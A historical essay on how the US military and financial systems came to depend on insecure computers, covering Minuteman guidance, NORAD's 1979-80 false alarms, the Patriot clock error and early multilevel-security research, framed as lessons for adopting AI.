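# How governments came to depend on insecure computers in weapons and financial markets, and what that history says about adopting AI

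## What it means to depend on an insecure technology

Since the 1950s governments have come to rely on digital computers to guide missiles, watch for enemy attack, move money and keep power and water flowing. Over the same period engineers and auditors, many of them working for those governments, reported that the machines were unreliable or open to attack. The published record is mostly American, because the United States has released the most audits and inquiries. This history matters again now that armed forces, banks and utilities are adopting artificial intelligence (AI), because researchers have published evidence of weaknesses in AI too.

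On a common reading of this history, governments adopt a powerful technology despite its known weaknesses, come to depend on it, and repair it only after losses. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) make a version of this argument about computing as a whole. Engineers made the basic design choices in the 1960s and 1970s, when malicious attacks were almost unknown, and so many machines now use those designs that replacing them all is not feasible. Vendors gain by building quickly on these old designs, while most of the risk falls on users and society. In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) extend the argument to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and expect security to cost more the longer developers wait to add it.

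The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, assembled much of the evidence on insecure weapons in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Its list of warnings begins in 1991, when the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, cautioned that society was growing more exposed to accidents and attacks as computers spread into physical processes. In 2007 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the military's growing dependence on information technology of very uneven trustworthiness a source of weakness. In 2013 the board listed weapons among the possible targets of attack. Yet officials told GAO that until around 2014, more than twenty years after the first warning on the list, the Department of Defense gave security little emphasis when it acquired weapons. This history does not settle whether the department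 waited for losses before making repairs, because GAO's evidence about particular weapons came from the department's own testers, who took control of them with fairly simple tools, and not from enemy attacks.

The claim joins several assertions that can be true or false separately. To test it against a particular case, one has to ask:

1. Was there a warning on record before dependence set in?
2. Did adoption go ahead anyway?
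3. Could people still use the old method afterwards?
4. Did repair follow a loss, or precede it?

A case fully supports the claim if a government adopted the technology after being warned that it was insecure, stopped using the old method, and fixed the flaw only after a loss. If engineers fixed the flaw after a test, or if operators fell back on paper and telephones during an outage, the case counts at least partly against the claim.

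It is easy to predict that computers will fail, so a general warning is limited evidence that officials knew what they were accepting. In *Unclassified Testimony for George J. Tenet* (1998), the Director of Central Intelligence told senators that the country's information infrastructure was vulnerable to a potentially devastating attack. That warning was too broad to help the manager of a particular weapon find a flaw to repair. A test report that names a flaw in a particular system is much better evidence.

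Safety engineers distinguish losses from hazards, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains. A loss is an accident or other undesired outcome, and a hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so. For example, a hired tester who breaks into a missile's computer has found a hazard. If the manufacturer then fixes the flaw, the repair has come before any loss, even if the test was embarrassing.

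### Vulnerability, threat and risk

GAO took its definitions from a 2014 National Research Council study of the US Navy's cyber defences. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to gain access to a system or to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading its data, altering the data or stopping the system from working. A threat is anything that can exploit a vulnerability to harm the system, on purpose or by accident. Risk depends on the threat (its intent and capabilities), the vulnerabilities (inherent or introduced) and the consequences (fixable or fatal).

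Nobody can put numbers into that function with much confidence, but it is still useful for explaining how risk can rise even when the machine doesn't change. The early internet protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, gave a receiving computer no way to verify the stated source of a message. Bucknall and colleagues recount that this mattered little to the small academic community that first used the network. Once strangers joined, the same vulnerability exposed the network to a new threat, because an attacker could use it to impersonate a trusted machine.

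Consequences can grow in the same way. When a government gives a computer a more important job, an old weakness becomes more dangerous, and GAO points out that a successful attack on a weapon may kill people. An official who accepted a weakness ten years ago may therefore have judged well at the time and still have left a serious risk. The definition also supports a fair defence of adopters, because a known weakness is only one part of risk. A government may reasonably decide that its enemies lack the means to exploit the weakness, or that going without the technology would be more dangerous.

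### Faults and attacks, known weaknesses and unknown ones

A fault, in the narrow sense, is an error in design, code or hardware that causes failure without an attacker. A software mistake that cuts out a car's engine on the motorway is a fault. An attack needs a person who intends the result. In 2015, for example, researchers remotely shut off the engine of a Jeep Cherokee and took control of its brakes. They got in through a component connected to the internet, then moved to the internal network that links the car's core controls.

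Computer scientists sometimes make this distinction differently. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call the cause of any error a fault, even if it is a hostile act, and define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external one to do harm. Their broader definition makes sense because the same careless line of code may crash a program one day and let in an intruder another. They also note that a fault can lie dormant, causing no error until something activates it.

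The narrow sense is still worth keeping, because random breakdowns and deliberate attacks have different remedies. Engineers protect a machine against random breakdown by installing a spare. Geer argues in *A Rubicon*, an essay on national security and technological dependence, that a spare of the same design makes matters worse against a deliberate attacker, since it repeats the vulnerability and gives him a second place to use it. A different mechanism that does the same job but fails differently does help. So years of trouble-free running, though decent evidence about random faults, are rather poor evidence about how a machine would withstand an attack.

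A known vulnerability is one that the responsible organisation has on record before the harm occurs. In March 2017, for example, a patch, or software correction, became available for a flaw in a web application used by the credit-reporting company Equifax. The company had not installed it by mid-May, when attackers used the flaw to expose personal data on more than 145 million people. GAO observes that public patches also help attackers, who can use them to locate the flaws. At the start of 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported broad agreement among participants at a meeting on AI and cyber risk that criminals and state-linked attackers still relied mainly on established methods, including exploiting known vulnerabilities, because these were still effective and profitable.

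Weapon programmes can have good reasons to delay patches. Officials of one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing one could take months. The caution makes sense, because a patch that disrupts a missile could do far more harm than one that disrupts an email system. Some deployed weapons can also receive new software only when they return to certain locations. GAO accepted that programmes had valid reasons to wait, but concluded that some weapons were operating with known vulnerabilities, possibly for long periods.

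Unknown vulnerabilities are harder to illustrate, since somebody has to discover them first. For about two decades academic cryptographers judged a system by its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against banks' cash machines and traced almost all of it to defective implementation, mistakes in deployment and the exploitation of human procedures, and almost none to broken mathematics. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses the episode to argue that evaluators look for the kinds of problems they were trained to find. Some bank employees may well have known about the sloppy procedures, so calling a vulnerability unknown requires saying who did not know about it. The definition of a known vulnerability therefore depends on the records of the organisation responsible for the system.

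Testing can reduce the number of unknown vulnerabilities but cannot eliminate them, so the recorded vulnerabilities are a minimum. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod point out that a program that reads a megabyte of data has far more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. The US National Academies, in *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025), found no metrics good enough to predict or verify how secure a system is. Organisations often fall back on penetration tests, in which hired or official testers try to break in, but the quality of these tests too often depends on the tester's skill and luck.

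### When use becomes dependence

A government depends on a technology once it can no longer do a task at the needed scale or speed without it. Avižienis and colleagues say that system A depends on system B to the extent that B's dependability affects A's. They define trust as "accepted dependence" and say a system should be dependable enough for the dependence others place on it. By that standard, a computer dependable enough to print a payroll report may not be nearly dependable enough to fire a weapon.

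Geer regards dependence as the source of risk, and stresses that whoever relies on a supplier also relies on whatever the supplier relies on, often without knowing it. A missile whose own software is sound, for example, may still miss if an attacker disables the navigation or command system that feeds it. In *Inherent Cyber Insecurity and Our National Security*, Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, calls the result a "security paradox," in which the systems that grant their users unprecedented powers also make them less secure.

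Keeping the old method matters so much because manual methods seldom fail together. Geer argues that each fails in its own way, while the software that replaces them tends to share weaknesses. He compares this to Ireland's adoption of the potato, which helped the population double in sixty years and left a majority living on potatoes and milk alone when the famine came. The danger was not apparent at first, when the potato was one food among several.

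Old methods also disappear when the people who practised them are gone. GAO noted that the US Navy had sought smaller crews for its ships for decades, partly because it assumed machines could take over manual tasks. A ship designed for a smaller crew may not have enough sailors to work the manual controls it may still carry.

Governments can keep an alternative alive by law. When Geer wrote, Massachusetts was the only US state that required shops to accept cash, so customers there could pay without using a card network. He concedes that manual methods are often inefficient but considers this a small sacrifice for resilience, though he gives no figure. Keeping such methods available means paying each year for staff, stock and practice that may go unused for a decade. Some tasks also have no old method worth keeping. No human crew can calculate the path of an incoming missile by hand in time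 to intercept it, so a missile defence system depends on computers from its first day of service.

### Who accepts the risk

US federal agencies formally accept the risk of using a computer system through a decision called an authorisation to operate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical security standards, specifies in its glossary entry *security authorization to operate* that a senior federal official makes this decision and explicitly accepts the system's remaining risk. That risk extends beyond the agency to individuals, other organisations and the nation, so the official accepts it partly on behalf of people who have no say. Older documents call the same step accreditation, and NIST wrote that a manager who accredits a system "accepts the associated risk".

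The entry for *authorizing official* describes someone with the authority to assume formal responsibility for running the system at an acceptable level of risk. NIST's security control for authorisation, which the security company Tenable reproduces in *Security Authorization*, treats this as an inherently federal responsibility, so a contractor cannot take it on. The control assigns the decision to officials who oversee the system's budget or are responsible for the work the system supports. These officials know what the agency would lose without the system, but they also have strong reasons to want it running.

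For weapons, several offices share the work. The programme office plans and builds the protections, military test organisations assess them, and the authorising official decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for the weapon to enter operation. The National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence and code-making service, does not review most weapon designs for vulnerabilities, though its officials told GAO they would advise a programme on request.

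An official who signs to accept a risk may not know its size. In a separate audit, GAO examined six inventory systems at the Defense Logistics Agency, which manages supplies for the armed forces. The agency had authorised all six without reporting complete and consistent information about security and risk, and it had no process for programme offices to review the documents before they reached the authorising official. The audit covered only six systems at one agency, so it cannot establish how common these failures are.

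An official is also much less free to refuse to authorise a system once the agency depends on it. An agency needs a valid authorisation before it puts a system into operation, and NIST requires one to keep the system in operation too. A refusal before the agency depends on the system causes a delay, but a refusal after the old method has gone would stop the work.

### What governments do in defence and in finance

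In defence, the government is both buyer and user. The Department of Defense decides what a weapon must do, signs the contract, accepts the delivery and sends the weapon into service. In 2018 it planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on developing its portfolio of major weapons, which gave it more power than most customers to insist on security. But GAO later found that the contracts for three of five weapon programmes contained no cybersecurity requirements when the department awarded them. The department's control is also limited because many weapons contain commercial or open-source software and inherit its vulnerabilities.

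Finance has no single buyer. Private exchanges, brokers and banks did most of the adopting, and the government met their computers in several capacities. The American arrangement looks roughly like this:

| Government's role | Example | Who chooses the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises stock exchanges and brokers | The exchanges and brokers |
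| Rule-maker | Congress and the regulators set the terms on which firms may trade | Private firms, within those terms |
| Debt issuer | The Treasury auctions government bonds, which investors then trade among themselves | The Treasury for its auctions; dealers and trading platforms for the later trading |
| Operator of payment systems | The Federal Reserve, the central bank, runs the Fedwire service for large transfers between banks | The Federal Reserve |

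"Adopting" therefore means different things in the two fields. A defence ministry adopts a computer by buying it and putting it to use. In finance, except for the systems that public bodies run themselves, a government adopts computers mostly by permitting their use. It lets exchanges automate, writes rules on the assumption that trading is automated, and borrows in markets that could not handle their volume by hand. The managers of a private exchange decide whether to run its trading system, under whatever rules the regulator has set, and no federal official signs an authorisation to operate. Either the managers or the regulator may have a warning on file. If the system fails, the Treasury may find it harder to borrow, even though no public official chose the system.

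## 1958 to 1991: Computers that guide missiles, warn of them and shoot them down

During the Cold War the United States armed forces used computers for jobs that people could not do fast enough, including steering nuclear missiles, sorting signals that might reveal an attack and aiming weapons at incoming warheads. These computers faced very different risks. The one inside a Minuteman missile worked alone after launch, while the warning computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, exchanged data with sensors and command posts around the world.

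### Steering a missile without outside help

The Minuteman, an intercontinental missile that entered service in 1962, steers by inertial guidance. Its own instruments measure its motion, so it needs no radio signal from the ground and, unlike many later weapons, none from satellites. *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024) describes the hardware, and Baylor (2016), in *A Simulation of Minuteman Trajectories*, reconstructs a whole flight. In outline, the method works like this:

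1. Gyroscopes hold a small platform in a fixed orientation. When the missile turns, they detect the change, and motors rotate the platform's mountings to cancel it.
2. Three accelerometers on the platform, set at right angles to one another, measure the missile's acceleration in each direction.
3. The computer multiplies each acceleration by the time that has passed and, after allowing for gravity, adds the result to the last known velocity. A missile that accelerates at 30 metres per second per second for a tenth of a second gains 3 metres per second.
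4. The computer multiplies velocity by time in the same way and adds the result to the last known position.
5. It compares the missile's position and velocity with those the flight plan requires, and swivels the rocket nozzles to reduce the difference.
6. When the missile has the exact velocity it needs to reach the target, the computer stops the engine and releases the warhead, which coasts the rest of the way.

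Small errors in a missile's velocity when its engine stops matter a great deal, because nothing corrects them afterwards. In Baylor's reconstruction of a flight to 5,500 nautical miles, the engine stopped after 181 seconds, at a height of 148 nautical miles and a speed of 22,659 feet per second. The warhead then coasted for more than half an hour. With these values, the standard formula for unpowered ballistic flight gives a miss of about 0.9 nautical miles (1.6 kilometres) beyond the target for a warhead released one foot per second too fast.

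Baylor's model treats the earth as a sphere that doesn't rotate, so nobody could aim a real missile with it, but it gives a fair idea of the size of the errors. The later Minuteman III was accurate to about 200 metres. By the same rough arithmetic, an error of 4 centimetres per second in the missile's final speed would be enough to make it miss by that much.

Engineers disagreed about whether instruments could be this good. *A Critical Meeting on the Development of Inertial* reproduces a reply from a supporter of the method to a critic. The supporter calculated that accelerometers accurate to one part in ten thousand would cause a navigation error of no more than about 4,000 feet. He conceded that the critic was right about gyroscopes, whose slow drift was an even more serious source of error.

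Radio guidance was often more accurate. *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System* compares two versions of Atlas, an earlier intercontinental missile. One combined radio guidance with inertial instruments, and the other was purely inertial. At about 5,500 nautical miles, half of the radio-guided missiles should land within 0.44 nautical miles of the target, while half of the purely inertial ones should land within 1.25. The inertial version did better only at the longest range compared, about 8,700 nautical miles. On these figures, the air force had to give up some accuracy at most ranges to get a missile whose steering an enemy could not jam.

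In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1993) argues that missiles became more accurate because a network of engineers, laboratories, firms and military services worked to make them so, not because technology naturally improves or because governments simply demanded it. A student's response published by MIT OpenCourseWare quotes him as saying that people also used uncertainty about accuracy to argue for manned bombers, radio guidance, larger warheads and cancelling the MX, a later missile. Officials who heard such a warning therefore had some reason to ask what the speaker wanted them to buy or cancel, though a rival's warning could still be correct.

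### Why the missile carried a digital computer

Atlas carried an analogue computer, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. Its designers wanted to use delta guidance, in which the missile steers back towards a path that engineers calculated in advance. FORCE's book extract *How one man's vision and determination led to unexpected breakthrough* explains that the idea was simple but hard to implement in analogue hardware. The designers had to set a lot of reference data beforehand and add equipment to compensate for errors in the time of flight.

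A digital computer made this easier, since it stores its instructions and data as numbers that technicians can replace. The first Minuteman used delta guidance on a digital computer, the D-17B, which could do at most 12,800 additions a second and kept everything on a disk of 2,727 words. Later Minutemen had better computers and moved towards calculating a new path in flight. New targets also became easier to load. According to *Missile Guidance System*, a mainframe computer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, worked out the targeting data, and the air force loaded it into the missile from tape. The Minuteman II's computer could store several targets.

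In flight, the missile's computer was about as isolated as a computer can be. Just before launch, a small explosive charge threw a switch that cut the reset, enable and disable lines from the silo, and the missile then shed its last cable. To interfere with the steering, an attacker would have had to reach the equipment, the tapes or the staff on the ground before launch, and the air force guarded these closely. Before anyone could work on the computer, a special team erased its memory, and another team reloaded it afterwards.

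The isolation did not extend to the silo, where cables supplied power, cooling and signals, and where the Minuteman II's computer also decoded communications. In December 1964 an airman removed a fuse with a screwdriver, causing a short circuit that sent current through a cable into the missile. The current fired a small rocket, which knocked the nuclear warhead off the top. The warhead fell 75 feet to the silo floor. Nobody was hurt, and the computer played no part in the accident.

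Engineers also fixed at least one important weakness before it caused any loss. The air force installed one model of computer in the first 60 Minuteman IIs, then realised that radiation from a nearby nuclear explosion could disrupt it. The next model was protected against radiation.

### NORAD gets a standard computer

Unlike the Minuteman's makers, who built a computer to suit the missile, NORAD had to fit its work to a computer that others had chosen. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), when NORAD's first computers became operational in 1966, officials knew the machines would not meet growing needs for very long. In 1970 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set out to standardise computers across the military's worldwide command system. NORAD concluded that the standard machines would be inadequate for its work, but the air force and the Joint Chiefs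 told it to use them.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that the standard equipment was not designed for real-time work, in which a computer must respond to events as they happen, so programmers had to write extra software to compensate. That cost nearly $3 million a year, close to a quarter of NORAD's software resources. In 1978 GAO had found that NORAD had to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements indefinitely because it lacked computer capacity. NORAD had also asked for a large scientific computer to track objects in space, but the air force and the Joint Chiefs gave it the standard type despite its protests. NORAD therefore had to track most of the more than 4,000 objects by less accurate methods than it had planned.

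GAO blamed the delays on divided management as well as on the computers. Eight contractors worked under four air force contracting offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The upgrade ran five years late, and the air force's inspector general judged it a failure because it did not meet its users' needs.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

NORAD began using the new system in 1979, although testing was not scheduled to finish until November 1981. On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack entered the live warning computers by mistake, and they reported a mass raid. NORAD had been testing software on the same computers it used to detect real attacks. It later set up a separate test centre at a cost of $16 million.

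The second episode began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, so they could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The command centre at the Pentagon received warnings too, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

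The officers had good evidence that something was wrong with the data, and they decided within minutes that the warnings were false. Their sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. Strategic Air Command could check the sensors itself because satellites and radars that watched for submarine missiles sent it data directly as well as through NORAD.

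NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause, and on 6 June the false warnings went out again. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. Investigators traced the error to a chip in the equipment that assembled outgoing messages. NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff could not see what the equipment was sending, so they did not know it was reporting an attack.

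The repairs dealt with this design as well as the chip. NORAD changed the test messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings, added a check that each message went out as written, and installed a display showing what the other command posts were receiving. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct data before alerting the bombers.

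People can still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to starting a nuclear war, since people checked the data at every step and only senior leaders could order an attack. GAO, however, told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." The senators' argument is fairly convincing for those two days, but they also asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had preceded it. If a warning were real, spending three minutes checking it would leave less time to respond.

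GAO investigated and found no evidence that the military's purchase of poor computers, despite NORAD's objections, had caused the false alarms. It attributed them to mistakes in operating procedures and to software that did not check outgoing messages. GAO worked to a tight deadline and relied largely on existing documents, so it could have missed an indirect connection. Still, a faster computer with the same message format and the same bad chip would also have sent false warnings. NORAD was right to warn about capacity, but it did not predict these failures.

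Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country "could not do this task without computers." That dependence helps to explain why the old system stayed in use while its replacement fell behind schedule. In 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, NORAD still had incompatible computers and false events were still occurring. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that no phase of five modernisation programmes was in operation after almost eight years of work.

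### The Patriot's clock

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, to a tiny timekeeping error. The Patriot was designed to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and its designers expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army used it against Scuds, Iraqi ballistic missiles that flew more than twice as fast, and left Patriot batteries running in one place for days.

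When a Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. It then processed radar signals only from a window around that point. The computer counted the time since it was switched on as a whole number of tenths of a second, which it had to convert into seconds to make the prediction.

One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer could hold only 24 binary digits, so it cut the number short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds on each tick. After 100 hours it had counted 3.6 million ticks:

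3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO gives the error as 0.3433 seconds and says that it shifted the window by 687 metres. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere for the Scud, approximately 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second), the shift would be about 575 metres. All the distances in GAO's table fit a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, allowing for rounding, so its staff probably used that round figure for the table. GAO does not explain the difference, or why the error did not cancel out, as it would have if the computer had subtracted one clock reading from another with the same error.

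The difference in speed does not affect the conclusion, because the shift grew in proportion to running time. Data from Israel had shown a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. At that rate it would reach 50 per cent after about 20 hours, enough for the Patriot to lose its target, and 250 per cent after 100 hours.

The warning and the repair both came before the disaster, as the dates show:

| Date in February 1991 | Event |
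|---|---|
| 11 | The army's Patriot office receives the Israeli data |
| 16 | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 | It warns users about "very long run times" without saying how long |
| 25 | A Scud hits a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and kills 28 Americans |
| 26 | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

The battery responsible for defending the air base at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to engage the Scud. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that the attack wounded 97 people.

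The army also never calculated when the Patriot would stop working, because officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more. Anyone with the Israeli figures could have done the calculation by hand. The army learned of the fault from data recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their systems. American commanders had chosen not to attach recorders because they feared that the devices might shut the system down.

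Crews could have avoided the error by restarting the system every few hours to reset the clock. Each restart would have left a gap of 60 to 90 seconds in the defence, but instructions to restart at least every eight hours could have reached Dhahran well before the new software did. Engineers had dealt with a similar problem long before in the early Minuteman computer, whose speed depended on a disk that did not turn at a perfectly steady rate. The computer compared its timing with an exact signal every second and corrected its calculations.

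### The four questions

| Question | Minuteman guidance | NORAD's computers | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a warning before dependence? | Yes, about accuracy | Yes, about capacity | No record of one about the clock; the fault came to light in wartime use |
| Did adoption go ahead anyway? | Yes | Yes | The army kept using it while preparing a correction |
| Could people still use the old method? | Not to steer the missile, though bombers remained in service | No, but officers could check direct sensor data and telephone one another | No manual method could replace it |
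| Did repair follow a loss? | Protection against radiation came first | Repairs followed false alarms, but no deaths or attack | The correction came before the deaths but arrived after them |

None of the three cases fully supports the claim that governments ignore warnings, become dependent and make repairs only after a loss. NORAD comes closest, because the military overruled an accurate objection and then spent many years trying to replace the computers. But the objection was about capacity, and the repairs to the message system followed false alarms that people had caught in time, rather than a loss.

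These cases are also much better evidence about computer faults than about attacks on computers. No enemy entered false data at NORAD or altered the Patriot's clock. Numbers that made no sense helped officers recognise the June warnings as false, but an intruder could have chosen numbers that looked like a real missile attack.

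## 1967 to 1996: The military tries to secure its shared computers, and gives up

During the 1960s the US armed forces began to buy computers that many people could use at once. These computers had to keep each user's secrets from the others, which guards, locks and separate rooms had done until then. Government experts soon warned that no available computer could do this reliably, and the air force paid for research into one that could.

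### Several users in one memory

Early computers ran programs in batches. A user handed in punched cards, the machine ran one job after another, and the user came back hours later for the printout. The consultant James Anderson explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) that batch processing had kept classified data fairly safe, because staff could isolate a secret job and take whatever precautions it needed.

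Time-sharing ended that separation. A time-sharing computer worked on each user's program for a fraction of a second in turn, so people at separate terminals each seemed to have the machine to themselves. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts that programmers could now correct a mistake at once instead of waiting hours to learn whether a program had run. By 1963 a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could serve 24 people at a time. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid for much of this early work.

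The users' programs and data have to share the computer's main memory. The machine gives each program a range of memory and stops it from writing outside that range, since a faulty program could otherwise damage another. Several products of the 1960s did this, but they did not stop programs from reading each other's memory. Read access may be all a spy needs, but designers who expected only accidents had little reason to prevent it.

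Experts described the problem in public in April 1967, at a computer conference in Atlantic City. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), Willis Ware of the research organisation RAND listed ways information could leak. These included tapped telephone lines, radio emissions from the circuits, a maintenance engineer who rewires the machine, and a clever user who alters the operating system, the software that controls the other programs. Ware assumed spies would try these methods but gave no example of one who had.

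Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told the same audience that users' programs "must be considered to be hostile". The NSA had found no university or commercial system that was good enough. Peters wanted an operating system that blocked unauthorised reading as well as writing, and whose most sensitive code was short enough to test thoroughly. A responsible official would then have to approve it. He estimated that a proper design would probably cost at most 10 per cent more than a minimally acceptable one. But he had only sketched the design, so his figure was little better than a guess.

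### The Ware and Anderson reports

Around this time a defence contractor proposed to sell commercial customers time on a computer it was using for work on a classified aircraft. The Department of Defense realised it had no policy for this. In October 1967 the Defense Science Board set up a task force under Ware, and its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, came out in 1970.

The task force concluded that existing technology could make a shared computer acceptably safe if every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal on protected lines. It found that nothing available could secure a computer that some users without clearances reached from unprotected terminals. It advised against putting classified data on such a machine unless the owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure.

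Security rules then prohibited the military from using shared computers. Ware's group warned of the risks but wanted the department to relax the ban and allow limited use, because engineers could not learn to protect these systems without running some. The department kept the group's report classified until 1975, although the group had used only information available in a good technical library and wanted industry to read the report.

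Roger Schell, an air force major, complained that Ware's group had listed the problems but offered almost no solutions. In February 1972 he commissioned a second panel, for which Anderson wrote the report. The air force wanted multilevel computers, which people with different clearances could share. The panel found that no existing system could do this securely. Official testers, known as tiger teams, had been trying to get round the controls of various computers, and Anderson wrote that "none of the known tiger team efforts has failed to date".

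He blamed the original designs. Manufacturers had built their controls to contain accidents because they considered deliberate attack unrealistic in the commercial world. Engineers then had little chance of adding real security afterwards. One of his examples was the operating system of the military's standard command computers, which NORAD separately criticised for lacking capacity.

The air force could avoid relying on a computer's own controls, but every way of doing so was expensive. It could buy a separate machine for each level of secrecy. It could run secret and unclassified work at different hours and wipe the memory in between. Or it could clear every user for the most secret item in the machine and have someone check all the output by hand. The panel estimated that the air force was losing $100 million a year to these inefficiencies, and proposed an $8 million research programme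 to end them.

On those figures, the whole programme would have cost about as much as one month of the waste. This comparison makes the proposal look somewhat better than it was, because the $8 million would have paid for research, not for new computers across the air force, and any savings were years away. Several panel members also worked for organisations that later received research money, including the MITRE Corporation and Case Western Reserve University. But even if the panel had overstated the waste tenfold, a successful programme would have paid for itself within about a year of use.

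### What the testers did to Multics

The most revealing tests were on Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT had helped to develop with security in mind and that Honeywell sold. Schell and a colleague, Paul Karger, published their evaluation in 1974. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, an article for air force officers, judged that Multics had the best security design of any system his team had met. The team got in anyway:

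1. Multics first checked whether a user was entitled to the information he had asked for, and then carried out the request. The testers found that they could change the request after the check and before the computer acted on it. The designers had taken a shortcut here to make the system faster.
2. The testers used their access to alter the manufacturer's master copy of the operating system. They added a trap door, a hidden way past the security checks, which took up fewer than 10 instructions among 100,000.
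3. Honeywell could not find the trap door, even after it knew that one existed and how it worked. Because the trap door was in the master copy, Honeywell sent it out to every Multics site.
4. Multics had recorded the intrusion, so the testers edited the record.
5. Honeywell corrected all the flaws in a new version. The team broke into that one too, through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

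Other systems were easier to break into. On an IBM computer that held sensitive procurement data, the testers asked for the password file by name and the machine printed it. Officials had assured users of a major command system that its computer would be secure because the contract required it, but the testers found flaws so deep that evaluators judged them impractical to repair.

Schell was not a neutral witness, since he took part in every test he described, had commissioned Anderson's panel and was promoting his own remedy. But these results depend little on his judgement, because a tester either obtains the passwords or doesn't. Their main limitation is that the testers had legitimate accounts, so they showed what a disloyal user could do but not that any had done it.

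More generally, Schell doubted that testing could show a computer was secure, because new testers kept finding new holes after earlier teams had finished, and repairs often had holes of their own. An attacker needs only one flaw, so a designer has to find them all. Schell worried that when a tiger team eventually failed to break in, officials might take its failure as proof that the computer was secure.

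### The security kernel

The remedy that Schell proposed and Anderson's panel adopted was the security kernel, a small part of the system that checks every access to data. In outline, it works like this:

1. A program asks to open a file. The hardware does not let the program reach the file directly, so the program has to call the kernel.
2. The kernel looks up the clearance of the person for whom the program is running, and the classification of the file.
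3. It compares the two under fixed rules, then allows or refuses the access.

This works only if the kernel checks every access, no other program can alter it, and it is small enough for people to verify. The rest of the operating system can then contain mistakes, or even a spy's trap door, without exposing secrets, because it too has to go through the kernel. Reviewers no longer have to search 100,000 instructions for ten bad ones. A demonstration kernel that MITRE built for a small commercial computer had only about 1,000 instructions.

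Two MITRE researchers, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, supplied the rules in mathematical form. Suppose each level of secrecy has a number, from unclassified at 0 to top secret at 3. The rules are then:

- A program may read a file only if the user's clearance ≥ the file's classification.
- A program that is reading file A may write to file B only if B's classification ≥ A's classification.

The need for the rule on writing is less obvious. Suppose a colonel with a top-secret clearance runs a Trojan horse, a useful program designed to secretly copy whatever it reads into an unclassified file. The rule on reading does not help, because the colonel is entitled to read top-secret documents. The rule on writing blocks the copy even if nobody discovers that the program is malicious.

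Bell and LaPadula also proved that if a computer starts in a secure state, as they defined it, and every change obeys the rules, it stays secure. Engineers would only have to show that the kernel followed the rules, instead of imagining every possible attack as testers did.

Real computers needed some programs that could not follow the rules. A program that manages a shared printer, for example, has to read top-secret documents and also pass unclassified ones to the print queue, which breaks the rule on writing. Engineers had to exempt such programs and then verify them in addition to the kernel.

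Information could also escape by routes the rules did not cover, known as covert channels. For example, many computers block changes to a file while someone else is reading it. A top-secret program could open and close an unclassified file in a pattern while an uncleared program kept trying to write to it. Each blocked write would stand for a one and each successful write for a zero, so the first program could send a secret document one digit at a time. Designers could slow these channels down, but they could not remove them all without making the computer much worse for honest users.

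In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory claimed that one could prove Bell and LaPadula's theorem even for a plainly insecure computer. His example was an imaginary machine that answers every request by lowering all its files and users to the lowest level of secrecy. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted the Bell-LaPadula model.

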